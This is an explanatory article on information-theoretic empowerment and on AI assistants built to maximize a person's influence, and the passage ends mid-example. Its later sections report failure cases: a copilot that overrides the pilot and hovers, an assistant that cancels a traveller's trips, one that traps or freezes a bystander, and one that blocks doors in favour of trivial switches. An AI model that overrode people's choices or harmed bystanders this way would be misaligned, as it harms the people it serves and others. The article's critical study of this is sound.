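# Information-Theoretic Empowerment: When Maximizing a Person's Influence Goes Wrong

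## How a person's influence is measured in bits

Empowerment is a number that describes how much an agent (an animal, a robot, a human being) can affect its own future. It is measured in bits, the unit of information, because its definition treats the agent's actions as messages sent through the world. The more reliably someone could work out the actions from what happened afterwards, the more influence the agent has. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005. They wanted a general measure for agents with no particular task, and reasoned that money, status and mobility are all worth having because they let people do more things. Their slogan, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

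Other researchers later proposed computing the same number for a human and building AI assistants that try to increase it. The idea is appealing because an assistant often does not know what the person wants, but it may still be able to put more outcomes within their reach. Whether a higher number gives the person more useful control depends on exactly what it measures.

### States, actions and policies

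Time moves in steps. A *state* is a description of the whole situation at one step, including where the person stands, which lamps are on, and whether the door is locked. An *action* is something the person can choose to do at that step, such as pressing a button or waiting. Each combination of state and action has a set of probabilities for the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it can involve chance, such as pressing the button 70% of the time in a given state and otherwise waiting. The assistant also has its own actions and policy. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that results from everyone's choices.

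### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, since one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, since it takes two such questions. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually, but not always, right.

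*Mutual information* is how many bits, on average, knowing one variable tells you about another. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's early years, write it as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once you know X. If X determines Y, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the entropy of Y. If X and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero.

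Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that X provides exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X, so it cannot measure influence on its own. For example, whether people are carrying umbrellas provides a good deal of information about whether the streets are wet, but leaving umbrellas at home does not dry the streets. Salge and colleagues therefore interpret the formula causally. The analyst sets each action, as in an experiment, and records the probabilities of the outcomes, rather than observing which actions happen to occur with which outcomes.

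### Channel capacity and empowerment

A *channel*, in information theory, is anything that takes an input x and delivers an output y with some probability p(y | x). A noisy telephone line is a channel. How much information gets through depends on the line, and also on how often the sender uses each input; someone who only ever says "yes" conveys nothing over a perfect line. *Channel capacity* removes the dependence on the sender. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve:

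$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Empowerment is this quantity with actions as the input and the future as the output. In Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005), the input is a sequence of n actions by an agent who may choose any sequence whatever, and the output is what the agent senses n steps later. For a starting state s:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n \,;\, S_{n} \mid s).$$

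The n-step empowerment of a state s is the maximum information, in bits, that the state after n steps can provide about the sequence of n actions taken from s. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence.

The original definition counts only influence that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon may know that you can make one particular neuron fire, but if you never notice any effect, that ability adds nothing to your score. If a person sees the whole state, their influence on what they sense equals their influence on the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), which studies a person helped by an assistant, assumes throughout that the person sees the whole state.

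### Buttons, grids and a bad switch

Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, and a person presses each button with probability 1/4. The lamp that lights up has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing which button was pressed leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other probabilities would give more, because four outcomes cannot have more than 2 bits of entropy, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits.

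If all four buttons on the panel instead light the same lamp, the outcome is certain whatever the person does, so its entropy is 0 and so is the empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues therefore warn against simply counting the actions an agent can perform, since a hundred actions with the same perceived result give it no control.

In an intermediate case, two of a panel's four buttons light the same lamp. The person's influence is greatest when the three possible outcomes are equally likely, which happens if they press each of the two unique buttons a third of the time and each of the duplicates a sixth of the time. Their influence is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

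The general rule is now easy to see. In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, H(S | A) is always zero, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and its value is then the logarithm of how many there are. Hence

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2(\text{number of distinguishable outcomes the person can reach}).$$

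The score depends on how many outcomes the agent can distinguish. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an infinite grid where it could step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but many of them lead to the same cell, and only 61 cells are reachable. The score is therefore log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, everywhere on the grid. Adding a fixed box blocks some paths and slightly lowers the score near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the agent can push raises the score to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now end up in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent cannot perceive the pushable box, the score is again 5.93 bits everywhere. These differences come from changes to the world's dynamics or the agent's sensor, since the formula was the same in every version.

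Real controls sometimes fail. Suppose a two-way switch puts a lamp in the wrong position 10% of the time, whether the person chooses "on" or "off". If the person chooses each setting half the time, the lamp is on half the time, which is 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the choice still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, the same as for a coin that lands one way nine times in ten. The empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It is this low because a wrong result looks exactly like a right one. If each failure instead blew a fuse and left the lamp in a visible third condition, the same 10% failure rate would give an empowerment of 0.9 bits.

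### Computing the score when there is noise

For the switch, the best way of choosing inputs follows from symmetry. In general it has to be computed, and the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto found independently in 1972. In Salge and colleagues' account for empowerment, the algorithm needs the full table of probabilities p(s | a), with one row per action sequence, and runs as follows.

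1. Start with a guess for the distribution over action sequences, usually the uniform one. No sequence may start at probability zero, because every later step multiplies, and a zero stays a zero.
2. For each sequence a, compute how far its outcomes stand out from the average mixture of outcomes: $d_a = \sum_s p(s\mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_b p(s\mid b)\,p(b)}$.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d_a}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. (With natural logarithms the factor is $e^{d_a}$.)
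4. Take the average of the $d_a$, recomputed for the new distribution, as the current estimate of empowerment. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops moving.

Suppose a panel has three buttons. "Red" always lights a red lamp, "green" always lights a green one, and "random" lights either with equal chance. The mixture of outcomes is half red and half green in every round, so $d$ is 1 for the two reliable buttons and 0 for the random one.

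| Round | Red | Green | Random | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.94 |

The estimate rises towards 1 bit, which is correct because the random button adds nothing that the other two do not already provide. The random button's probability shrinks towards zero. The practical problem is the size of the table, which has nearly ten million rows for five actions and ten steps.

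### Acting blind and acting with feedback

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start and carries it out without observing the results. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, compare such sequences to scripts that run to the end regardless of what happens. A *closed-loop* version lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far, which is how people use things.

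When actions have noisy outcomes, a person who can see the results can have more influence than one who acts blind. For example, suppose a stiff button toggles a lamp on 90% of presses and does nothing otherwise. The lamp starts off, and the person can press or wait in each of two steps. Pressing once turns the lamp on with probability 0.9. Pressing twice without looking is much worse, because the second press usually undoes the first. Choosing among blind scripts gives the person at most about 0.76 bits of influence. A person who can look can press, check the lamp, and press again only if it is still off. This plan turns the lamp on 99% of the time, and the choice between it and leaving the lamp alone gives about 0.96 bits.

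Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would take far more computation. That guess has not held up well for noisy worlds. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Jimenez Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world with random resets in which the open-loop score, which ignores feedback, and the closed-loop score, which uses it, favour opposite places. In the middle of the grid, a longer blind script runs a greater risk of a reset, so the open-loop score there falls as scripts get longer, and it peaks inside a corridor in the corner. The closed-loop score in the middle rises with length, and an agent that follows it stays there. Tiomkin and colleagues likewise argue that an open-loop score will tend to understate an agent's control in settings where noise can push the agent into something irreversible. They also show that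 the two scores coincide in deterministic worlds.

But once actions can respond to states, plain mutual information between the two also counts the effect of states on actions. Suppose the button is dead and a fair coin flip decides at every step whether the lamp is on. A person presses the button if the lamp was on at the previous step and waits if it was off. Over two steps, the actions and lamp states share 1 bit, because the second action copies the first lamp state. Over eleven steps they share 10 bits, even though the person has no influence. Since empowerment takes a maximum over ways of acting, including this copying policy, a dead button would get a high score if influence were measured this way.

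*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, is the form of mutual information made for such sequences. For T steps of actions A and states S it is

$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t \,;\, S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next state beyond what the earlier states already gave. For the dead button, every term is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law, which says that the mutual information between two sequences equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. In the two-step lamp example, this gives 1 = 0 + 1, with the whole bit going from lamp to person. Without feedback, the directed information from states to actions is zero, and the directed information from actions to states equals the mutual information,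 so the open-loop definition did not need to distinguish them.

Philippe Capdepuy extended Klyubin's definition by replacing mutual information with directed information and maximizing over policies that can react to what happens along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of this for a person with an assistant. They report bits per window of T steps rather than per step and count the whole trajectory rather than only its end, which affects the size of the score. With a reliable toggle and three steps, the lamp can end in two conditions, which is 1 bit by Klyubin's 2005 definition, but it can pass through eight on-off histories, which is 3 bits by theirs. Their score is never lower than the open-loop, endpoint score and never exceeds T times the logarithm of the number of actions.

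### What the formula takes in and what it leaves out

**The assistant's policy is part of the channel.** The person's action does not produce the next state alone; the assistant is acting at the same time. To get the channel, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over whatever the assistant might do:

$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a, a_r),$$

where a is the person's action, $a_r$ the assistant's, and $\pi_r$ the assistant's policy. Take a switch with perfect wiring and an assistant that forces the lamp into the wrong position one time in ten. The person's empowerment is 0.53 bits, exactly as if the switch itself were faulty. If the assistant stops interfering, the score goes back to 1. So there is strictly no such thing as the empowerment of a state, only its empowerment given how the assistant behaves, and an assistant that maximizes the number is choosing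 the very channel whose capacity it maximizes.

The score also depends on what the formula assumes the person knows about that channel. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the switch's two positions are swapped. If the wiring is part of a state the person can see, the score is 1 bit every day. If the person cannot tell which way the switch is wired, "on" and "off" are each equally likely to lead to either result, and the score is 0. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that assuming knowledge of the state never lowers the score.

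Empowerment measures what a person could do from their current state, so the action distribution used to calculate it doesn't predict what they will do. For the four-button panel, the distribution that achieves 2 bits is pressing buttons uniformly at random, which hardly anyone does with a control panel. A person who always presses the button for their favourite lamp still has an empowerment of 2 bits. Their *realized influence*, the mutual information under their actual behaviour, is zero, because an observer who knows their habits learns nothing from the lamp. If they press the favourite half the time and split the rest equally among the other three buttons, their realized influence is about 1.79 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues stress the same point for artificial agents, noting that the action sequences inside the maximum are used only to calculate empowerment and the agent never carries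 them out.

**The formula contains no goal**, only actions, states, probabilities and a maximum. Klyubin and colleagues counted this as the measure's main advantage, since a score that does not depend on the task or on the meaning of a state applies equally to a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a robot. It also means that nobody has to supply a list of candidate goals, which later scores such as Heitzig and Potham's *individual power* require. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that if an animal in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes can see, a process that selects for empowerment will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Salge and colleagues add that an empowerment maximizer will not head for a goal state that somebody else wants if that state offers few options.

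A switch that gives the wrong result 10% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and so does one that gives the wrong result 90% of the time, because the uncertainty that remains about the result is the same. A switch that is wrong every time scores a full bit.

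## Assistants trained to increase a person's influence

The usual way to build a helpful assistant is to have it infer what the person wants and then act on that inference. Researchers formalize this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, and the machine estimates it from the person's behaviour. The estimate can be badly wrong when people act less rationally than the machine's model of them assumes, or when their real goal is not among the candidates the machine considers. The machine then works toward the wrong goal.

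An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment only needs to predict what the person's actions would lead to, so it cannot infer the wrong goal, as it could if it had to work out what the person wants.

### The case for leaving goals out

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself. They share the laws' aims but doubt that anyone can convey them to a robot in words. Courts still argue about what counts as harm, and a robot whose body and sensors differ from ours has no ready way to connect the word to its measurements. So they replace the laws with channel capacities. The person's empowerment replaces the law against harm. The capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors replaces obedience, and it is high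 when the robot stays within reach and responds predictably. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation.

The case for maximizing a person's empowerment rests on three premises. The first is that harm reduces a person's influence. Death removes it entirely, and injury or confinement lowers it. Salge and Polani also cite some evidence from living people, a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. The second premise is that the robot can predict the results of the person's next few actions, though it needs no theory of why the person would take them. The third is that the robot's own interference lowers the person's empowerment, which it does because the robot is part of the world the person acts on.

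A simulation illustrates this last premise. A laser blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot, which has no built-in rules about lasers or personal space. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them past, though blocking the beam raises it only if they are close enough to walk through. Their empowerment is low when the robot crowds them, and the robot's exact position makes no difference when it is far away.

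The premise about harm is the weakest of these. Pain and grief can leave a person's options unchanged, and people often gladly give up options. Salge and Polani did not offer the scheme as a complete ethics, and they treat the empowerment drives as secondary to the robot's job.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* is bolder. It applies the idea to AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, and concludes that such a system need not learn a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to acquire knowledge, money, health and influence along the way. Cannell holds that at least one of the following must be true:

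1. Instrumental convergence to empowerment is false in realistic environments.
2. Approximate empowerment is not a useful motivation for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximizes.

He finds the first three hard to accept, which leaves the fourth. If the fourth is true, anyone who can build a power-seeking AGI has already done most of the work of building a helpful one, and most technical objections to the helpful version apply equally to the selfish one.

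Even if the fourth claim is true, it is about engineering and does not establish that an agent serves people well by maximizing their empowerment. According to instrumental convergence, people gather influence as a means to other goals. Someone saving money for a house stops when they can buy it, but the objective of an assistant that maximizes their savings includes neither the house nor a point at which to stop.

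Cannell discusses some flaws in the formula. If the channel runs from actions to observations, a mirror gives a high score, so he recommends measuring influence on the state of the world instead. The maximum also covers every possible sequence of actions, including those nobody could find. Some short string of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to you, and under channel capacity, that money is as accessible as the money in your bank account. He suggests counting only the states that an agent with realistic limits could bring about.

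### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

The first assistant of this kind tested with real users, as far as its designers knew, came from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment". They add the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

$$R(s) = R_{\text{original}}(s) + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{person}}(s).$$

The original reward covers things that do not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on empowerment. In a toy illustration, a robot operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the person's goal wrongly picks B and opens that. An empowering robot opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

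Du and colleagues ran their first experiment on a simulated grid, where a simulated person walks greedily towards a goal cell and blocks too heavy for them stand in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. In one scenario two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in the other four blocks surround them in the centre. The grid is small enough to estimate empowerment directly, by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. They ran 100 trials with random goals and compared the results with those of goal inference. A trial failed if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps, and they averaged the steps over successful trials only.

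| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximizes the variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
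| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

An assistant that infers the person's goal does better than the empowering assistant when its list of candidate goals is short and correct. Otherwise it sometimes puts a block on top of the true goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, and both get stuck. The empowering assistant never gets stuck like this, but it is slow. In the centre scenario, the person takes about two and a half times as many steps as with an assistant that knows the goal.

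Channel capacity takes too long to compute while a person is at the controls, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a proxy for live use. The assistant simulates a few random futures from the current state and takes the variance of their end points. This variance can be higher where the person has less influence, even when there is no noise. Suppose one set of controls can put you at position 0 or position 10 on a line, and another can put you at any whole number from 0 to 9. If all the end points in each set are equally likely, the variance is 25 for the first set and 8.25 for the second, while the empowerment is 1 bit for the first and 3.32 bits for the second. Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

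Du and colleagues tested the variance bonus on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program can modify the player's inputs. It sees the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs but not the landing site. They trained one copilot with the bonus and one without. Both received a reward for landing in the right place, and the bonus had a weight of only 0.001, the best value from a search between 0.00001 and 10. The lander results therefore concern empowerment as a small supplement to a task reward, a much weaker proposal than Cannell's.

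The bonus most helped the simulated pilot that pressed a wrong button 30% of the time, raising its successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (38.4% without the bonus, 37.3% with it).

Then 20 people, aged 21 to 49, each played 25 practice rounds and 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowering one (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 on a seven-point scale against 5.55 for the ordinary one. They rated whether they had *sufficient control* of the craft at 4.7 with the empowering copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.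 Some players commented that the copilot steadied the craft at the expense of their control over the side thrusters. The study gives good evidence that the bonus helps people land, but weaker evidence that it makes them feel more in control, even though control is what the bonus is supposed to measure.

### Counting another agent's choices

Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques simplified the objective in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022). Their assistant maximizes another agent's *choice*, for example the number of states the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. In a deterministic world, the logarithm of that number is the agent's empowerment, so the two objectives rank situations identically. Another version uses the entropy of the states the agent would reach. This is quick to estimate, but it omits the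 subtraction in the formula for mutual information, so in a noisy world it also counts variety that the agent did not cause.

Cannell describes tests of these assistants. On a small grid, the assistant learned to open a door for the agent it was helping, called the leader, without any information about the leader's reward. In a game of tag, assistants trained to protect the leader's choices did better than assistants trained directly on the leader's success, perhaps because the leader's range of choices provides a training signal at every step, while success is rare. The assistant also had to get out of the way so that the leader could walk down a tunnel to a large reward. It did so when it planned far enough ahead, but with a short planning horizon it blocked the entrance, because the leader has few options inside a tunnel.

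### Learning the score from behaviour

Simulating random futures works on small grids but fails on large ones. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simulations with a learned estimate. It also replaces channel capacity, the most influence a person could have, with *effective empowerment*, the influence their actions actually have, because an assistant that learns by watching only sees what the person did, not what they might have done.

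At each step t they take the mutual information between the person's action and a future state S⁺. The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, therefore sets how far ahead the assistant looks: about ten steps for γ = 0.9 and about a hundred for γ = 0.99. The assistant maximizes the discounted sum

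$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A_t\,;S^+ \mid s_t)\Big],$$

in which each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, so it has a reason to act now in ways that increase the person's influence later.

The estimate comes from *contrastive learning*. A neural network learns to pick out the future that really followed a given state and pair of actions from a batch of futures taken from other moments. To do this well, it has to learn how much more likely each future is after that particular state and those actions than in general. A second network does the same without seeing the person's action. The difference between their two outputs estimates, up to a constant,

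$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a, a_r)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a_r)},$$

where a is the person's action and $a_r$ the assistant's. This is the assistant's reward. For example, if a lamp ends up lit after 80% of button presses but only 40% of the time overall, a press followed by a lit lamp earns log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. Averaged over many moments, the reward is the mutual information.

Myers and colleagues tested the method on harder versions of the AvE grid. With the original two blocks, both methods did about equally well and AvE learned faster. With more blocks (they went up to ten), the new method earned far more reward, and AvE fell below an assistant that moved at random. They then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which an assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook who imitates recorded human play. The scores are averages of the reward earned in each kitchen:

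| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

An assistant that moves at random beats AvE in all three kitchens and beats or matches reward inference in two of them, so the new method's large margins over those two methods partly reflect how poorly they did. The new method beats the random assistant by 21% to 40%, which is still a real gain for an assistant with no information about recipes. No real people took part in the experiments. The method has since had successors, including one for language models called Empower.

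The paper also contains what Myers and colleagues believe is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and giving people what they want. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the discounted sum above and J for the reward the person obtains, averaged over all the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, for γ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where e ≈ 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. The proof goes roughly as follows. In the very long run, the world forgets any single action. The action still carries information about the distant future, but only because both depend on the person's goal. The influence therefore cannot exceed the information that the person's actions carry about their goal. A person's actions carry such information only if some actions are worth more to them than others,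 since someone for whom every button is equally good presses at random. So a lot of influence requires a lot of attainable reward.

The guarantee needs several assumptions. The person must be noisily rational, choosing better actions more often in the particular way that β describes. Every state must be reachable, which rules out irreversible accidents. The person's possible rewards must also be spread evenly over all states, so that no state is more likely to matter to them than any other. This last assumption is unrealistic for people, and Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would require a correction term that favours the states more likely to matter.

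Even if we accept all this, the theorem only guarantees that the reward J is at least (e/β) times the square root of $\mathcal{E}$. With β = 10 and $\mathcal{E}$ = 0.5, this floor is 0.19 on a scale that runs to 1, and it falls as the person becomes more rational. An assistant could therefore raise its influence score, and with it the floor, while lowering the reward.

### Options are lost when used

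In the lander study, Du and colleagues found that a larger weight on the empowerment bonus made the copilot concentrate more on stability, and that too large a weight made it override the pilot and hover. They acknowledge that an assistant that optimizes mainly for empowerment can prevent landing altogether. Every pilot was trying to land, but landing lowers the empowerment score because a craft on the ground can't go anywhere, while a hovering one can go in many directions.

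The proxy probably made the problem worse. As Du and colleagues describe it, the bonus depends on where random control inputs would take the craft from its current state, not on where the pilot could take it while the copilot overrides them. The copilot would therefore still receive a high bonus if the pilot had lost all control of a hovering craft. The full definition of empowerment avoids this error because it counts the assistant's behaviour as part of the channel, but it still penalizes landing.

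In a small example, a traveller at home holds a ticket to any one of eight towns. Each morning they can leave for one of the towns or wait, so there are nine possible results and their empowerment is log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits. Once they have travelled, the ticket is gone and they have no further choices, so their empowerment is zero from then on. The assistant maximizes the discounted sum of the traveller's daily empowerment. The traveller wants to go and tries to leave every morning.

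If the assistant never interferes, the total is 3.17 bits, all from the first morning. Now let the assistant cancel each departure with probability q, which leaves the traveller at home with the ticket intact. The daily score falls, since the traveller can no longer count on leaving, but there are more mornings to add up. The total works out as

$$\frac{\log_2\!\big(1 + 8\cdot 2^{-h(q)/(1-q)}\big)}{1-\gamma q},$$

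where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

| Departures cancelled | Daily score (bits) | Total, γ = 0.9 | Total, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Half | 1.58 | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| Nine in ten | 0.39 | 2.05 | 3.57 |

With γ = 0.9, the assistant does best by leaving the traveller alone. With γ = 0.99, it does best by cancelling about nine departures in ten, so a traveller with a valid ticket waits ten days on average to use it. The formula counts the cancellations as lost influence, but the assistant still makes them because, by the same formula, the trip would reduce the traveller's influence more.

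Lowering γ fixes this case but causes problems in others. At γ = 0.9, options that open up 30 days from now have 4% of the weight of options today, compared with 74% at γ = 0.99. An assistant with the lower setting would therefore give little help with anything whose benefits come slowly, such as a training course. Myers and colleagues tried the extreme setting, γ = 0, and it performed far worse than their usual 0.9. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' tunnel, the leader had fewer options only for a while, and a longer horizon likewise helped by letting the assistant account for the options that came later. Longer horizons make temporary losses of options look smaller and permanent ones look larger. But many of the things people most want to do permanently reduce their options. Myers and colleagues mention having a child, which sharply limits where a family can go on holiday and which no assistant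 should try to prevent. Salge and Polani had described the same tendency in an agent that maximizes its own empowerment, which prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff but, rightly, does not jump.

In a discussion of the essay, Stephen Zhao raised the lander result with Cannell, along with cases of people who give up options for an experience, such as a trip in a submarine. Cannell conceded that an agent optimizing purely for our empowerment would always choose long-term empowerment over a short-term pleasure, even a $100 meal. But he thought the lander failed because of its settings. He said that machine-learning systems usually have some settings that make them useless, and that hovering is best only over a short horizon, since a craft that never lands eventually runs out of fuel. Zhao replied that the choice of horizon matters, because an assistant with too short a horizon is myopic,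 one with too long a horizon never lets you spend your money, and any fixed cutoff produces odd behaviour around it. He also argued that if too much empowerment can hurt people, it is not safe to maximize.

Zhao seems to have the better argument. The fuel argument works because hovering ends in a crash, which destroys even more options than landing does. But the traveller's ticket never expires, and a longer horizon only makes the interference worse for them. Cannell falls back on treating empowerment as a stand-in for the long-term part of what people want and modelling the short-term part separately, which he thinks is much easier. He says this is why the title includes "almost". It may well be easier, but it still requires inferring what people want, at least for everything they do for its own sake.

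### People the score leaves out

All of these experiments had an assistant and one agent to help. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander, a second simulated person whose influence is not part of the assistant's objective. Each person takes the shortest path to their own goal, which the assistant cannot see. The two do not compete, since their rewards are independent and they can share a goal cell, but they cannot walk through each other. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant with each of four objectives in turn: an estimate of empowerment, the AvE variance proxy, the number of reachable states, and the entropy of those states. The empowerment estimate assumes that the person acts at random, and it is a lower bound on the person's empowerment. Yang and colleagues call it a lower bound on the person's realized influence, which is not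 quite right, since a person with fixed habits has no realized influence.

They drew four small maps with different powers for the assistant, and the bystander lost influence on all four, under all four objectives. On one map, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which traps the bystander. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. On another map, the assistant has no body, can move any box, and can freeze the bystander for four steps. During training, it froze the bystander more and more often, and the user's empowerment rose as it did.

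We can't tell from these maps how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues generated 110 variants of the hallway map by moving the keys and goals, and the bystander lost influence in 106 of them. But every variant had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, which the designers had chosen to include a bottleneck. A later version of the paper, under a new title, uses randomly generated layouts. In its four settings, an empowerment-maximizing assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of layouts. Those are better estimates, but they still don't apply to a home or a hospital. The generator only accepts layouts in which boxes can trap the user at their starting position, and it places the other boxes away from the bystander's path.

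An obvious fix is for the assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. Compared with an assistant that served only the user, the bystander's reward rose but the user's fell significantly (p < 0.001). Yang and colleagues plot the user's loss but do not state its size. In the layout that the later version of the paper shows in detail, both people still did much better than with a random assistant. A one-page abstract of the project, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), had described extensions that let an assistant empower one person without harming another, but the full results are more mixed.

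The two maps described above fail for different reasons, and I would not expect one repair to be equally cheap for both.

On the hallway map, the assistant harms the bystander with no added benefit to the user, because no term in its objective distinguishes the harmful way of freeing the user from the harmless one. Even a tiny weight on the bystander's empowerment would make it choose the harmless way without reducing the user's empowerment. On the map with the freeze action, the action that helps the user also harms the bystander, so any weight large enough to stop the freezing also reduces the user's empowerment. Someone then has to decide how to weigh one person's influence against another's. A plain sum is one option, but Heitzig and Potham, for example, penalize inequality between people. Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to model what every bystander can do, which Yang and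 colleagues expect to become unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

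## Influence over outcomes that do not matter to the person

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can harm that person, because empowerment counts every outcome they can bring about, whether or not they would ever want it. The assistant can increase empowerment by giving them precise control over trivial outcomes, even while taking away everything they care about.

### Seven switches and four doors

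Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a small example. A person stands in a hall with four rooms off it and wants to be in one of them, but the assistant does not know which. The hall also has seven switches, which stay where the person leaves them but have no other effect. At each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip one switch or wait. Once in a room, the person stays there. The assistant can either keep the switches working and block all four doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

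The world is deterministic, so the person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different trajectories they can produce. With the doors blocked, heading for a room does the same thing as waiting. Each step then has eight distinguishable results (seven flips and "nothing happens"), which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories over three steps, or 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits.

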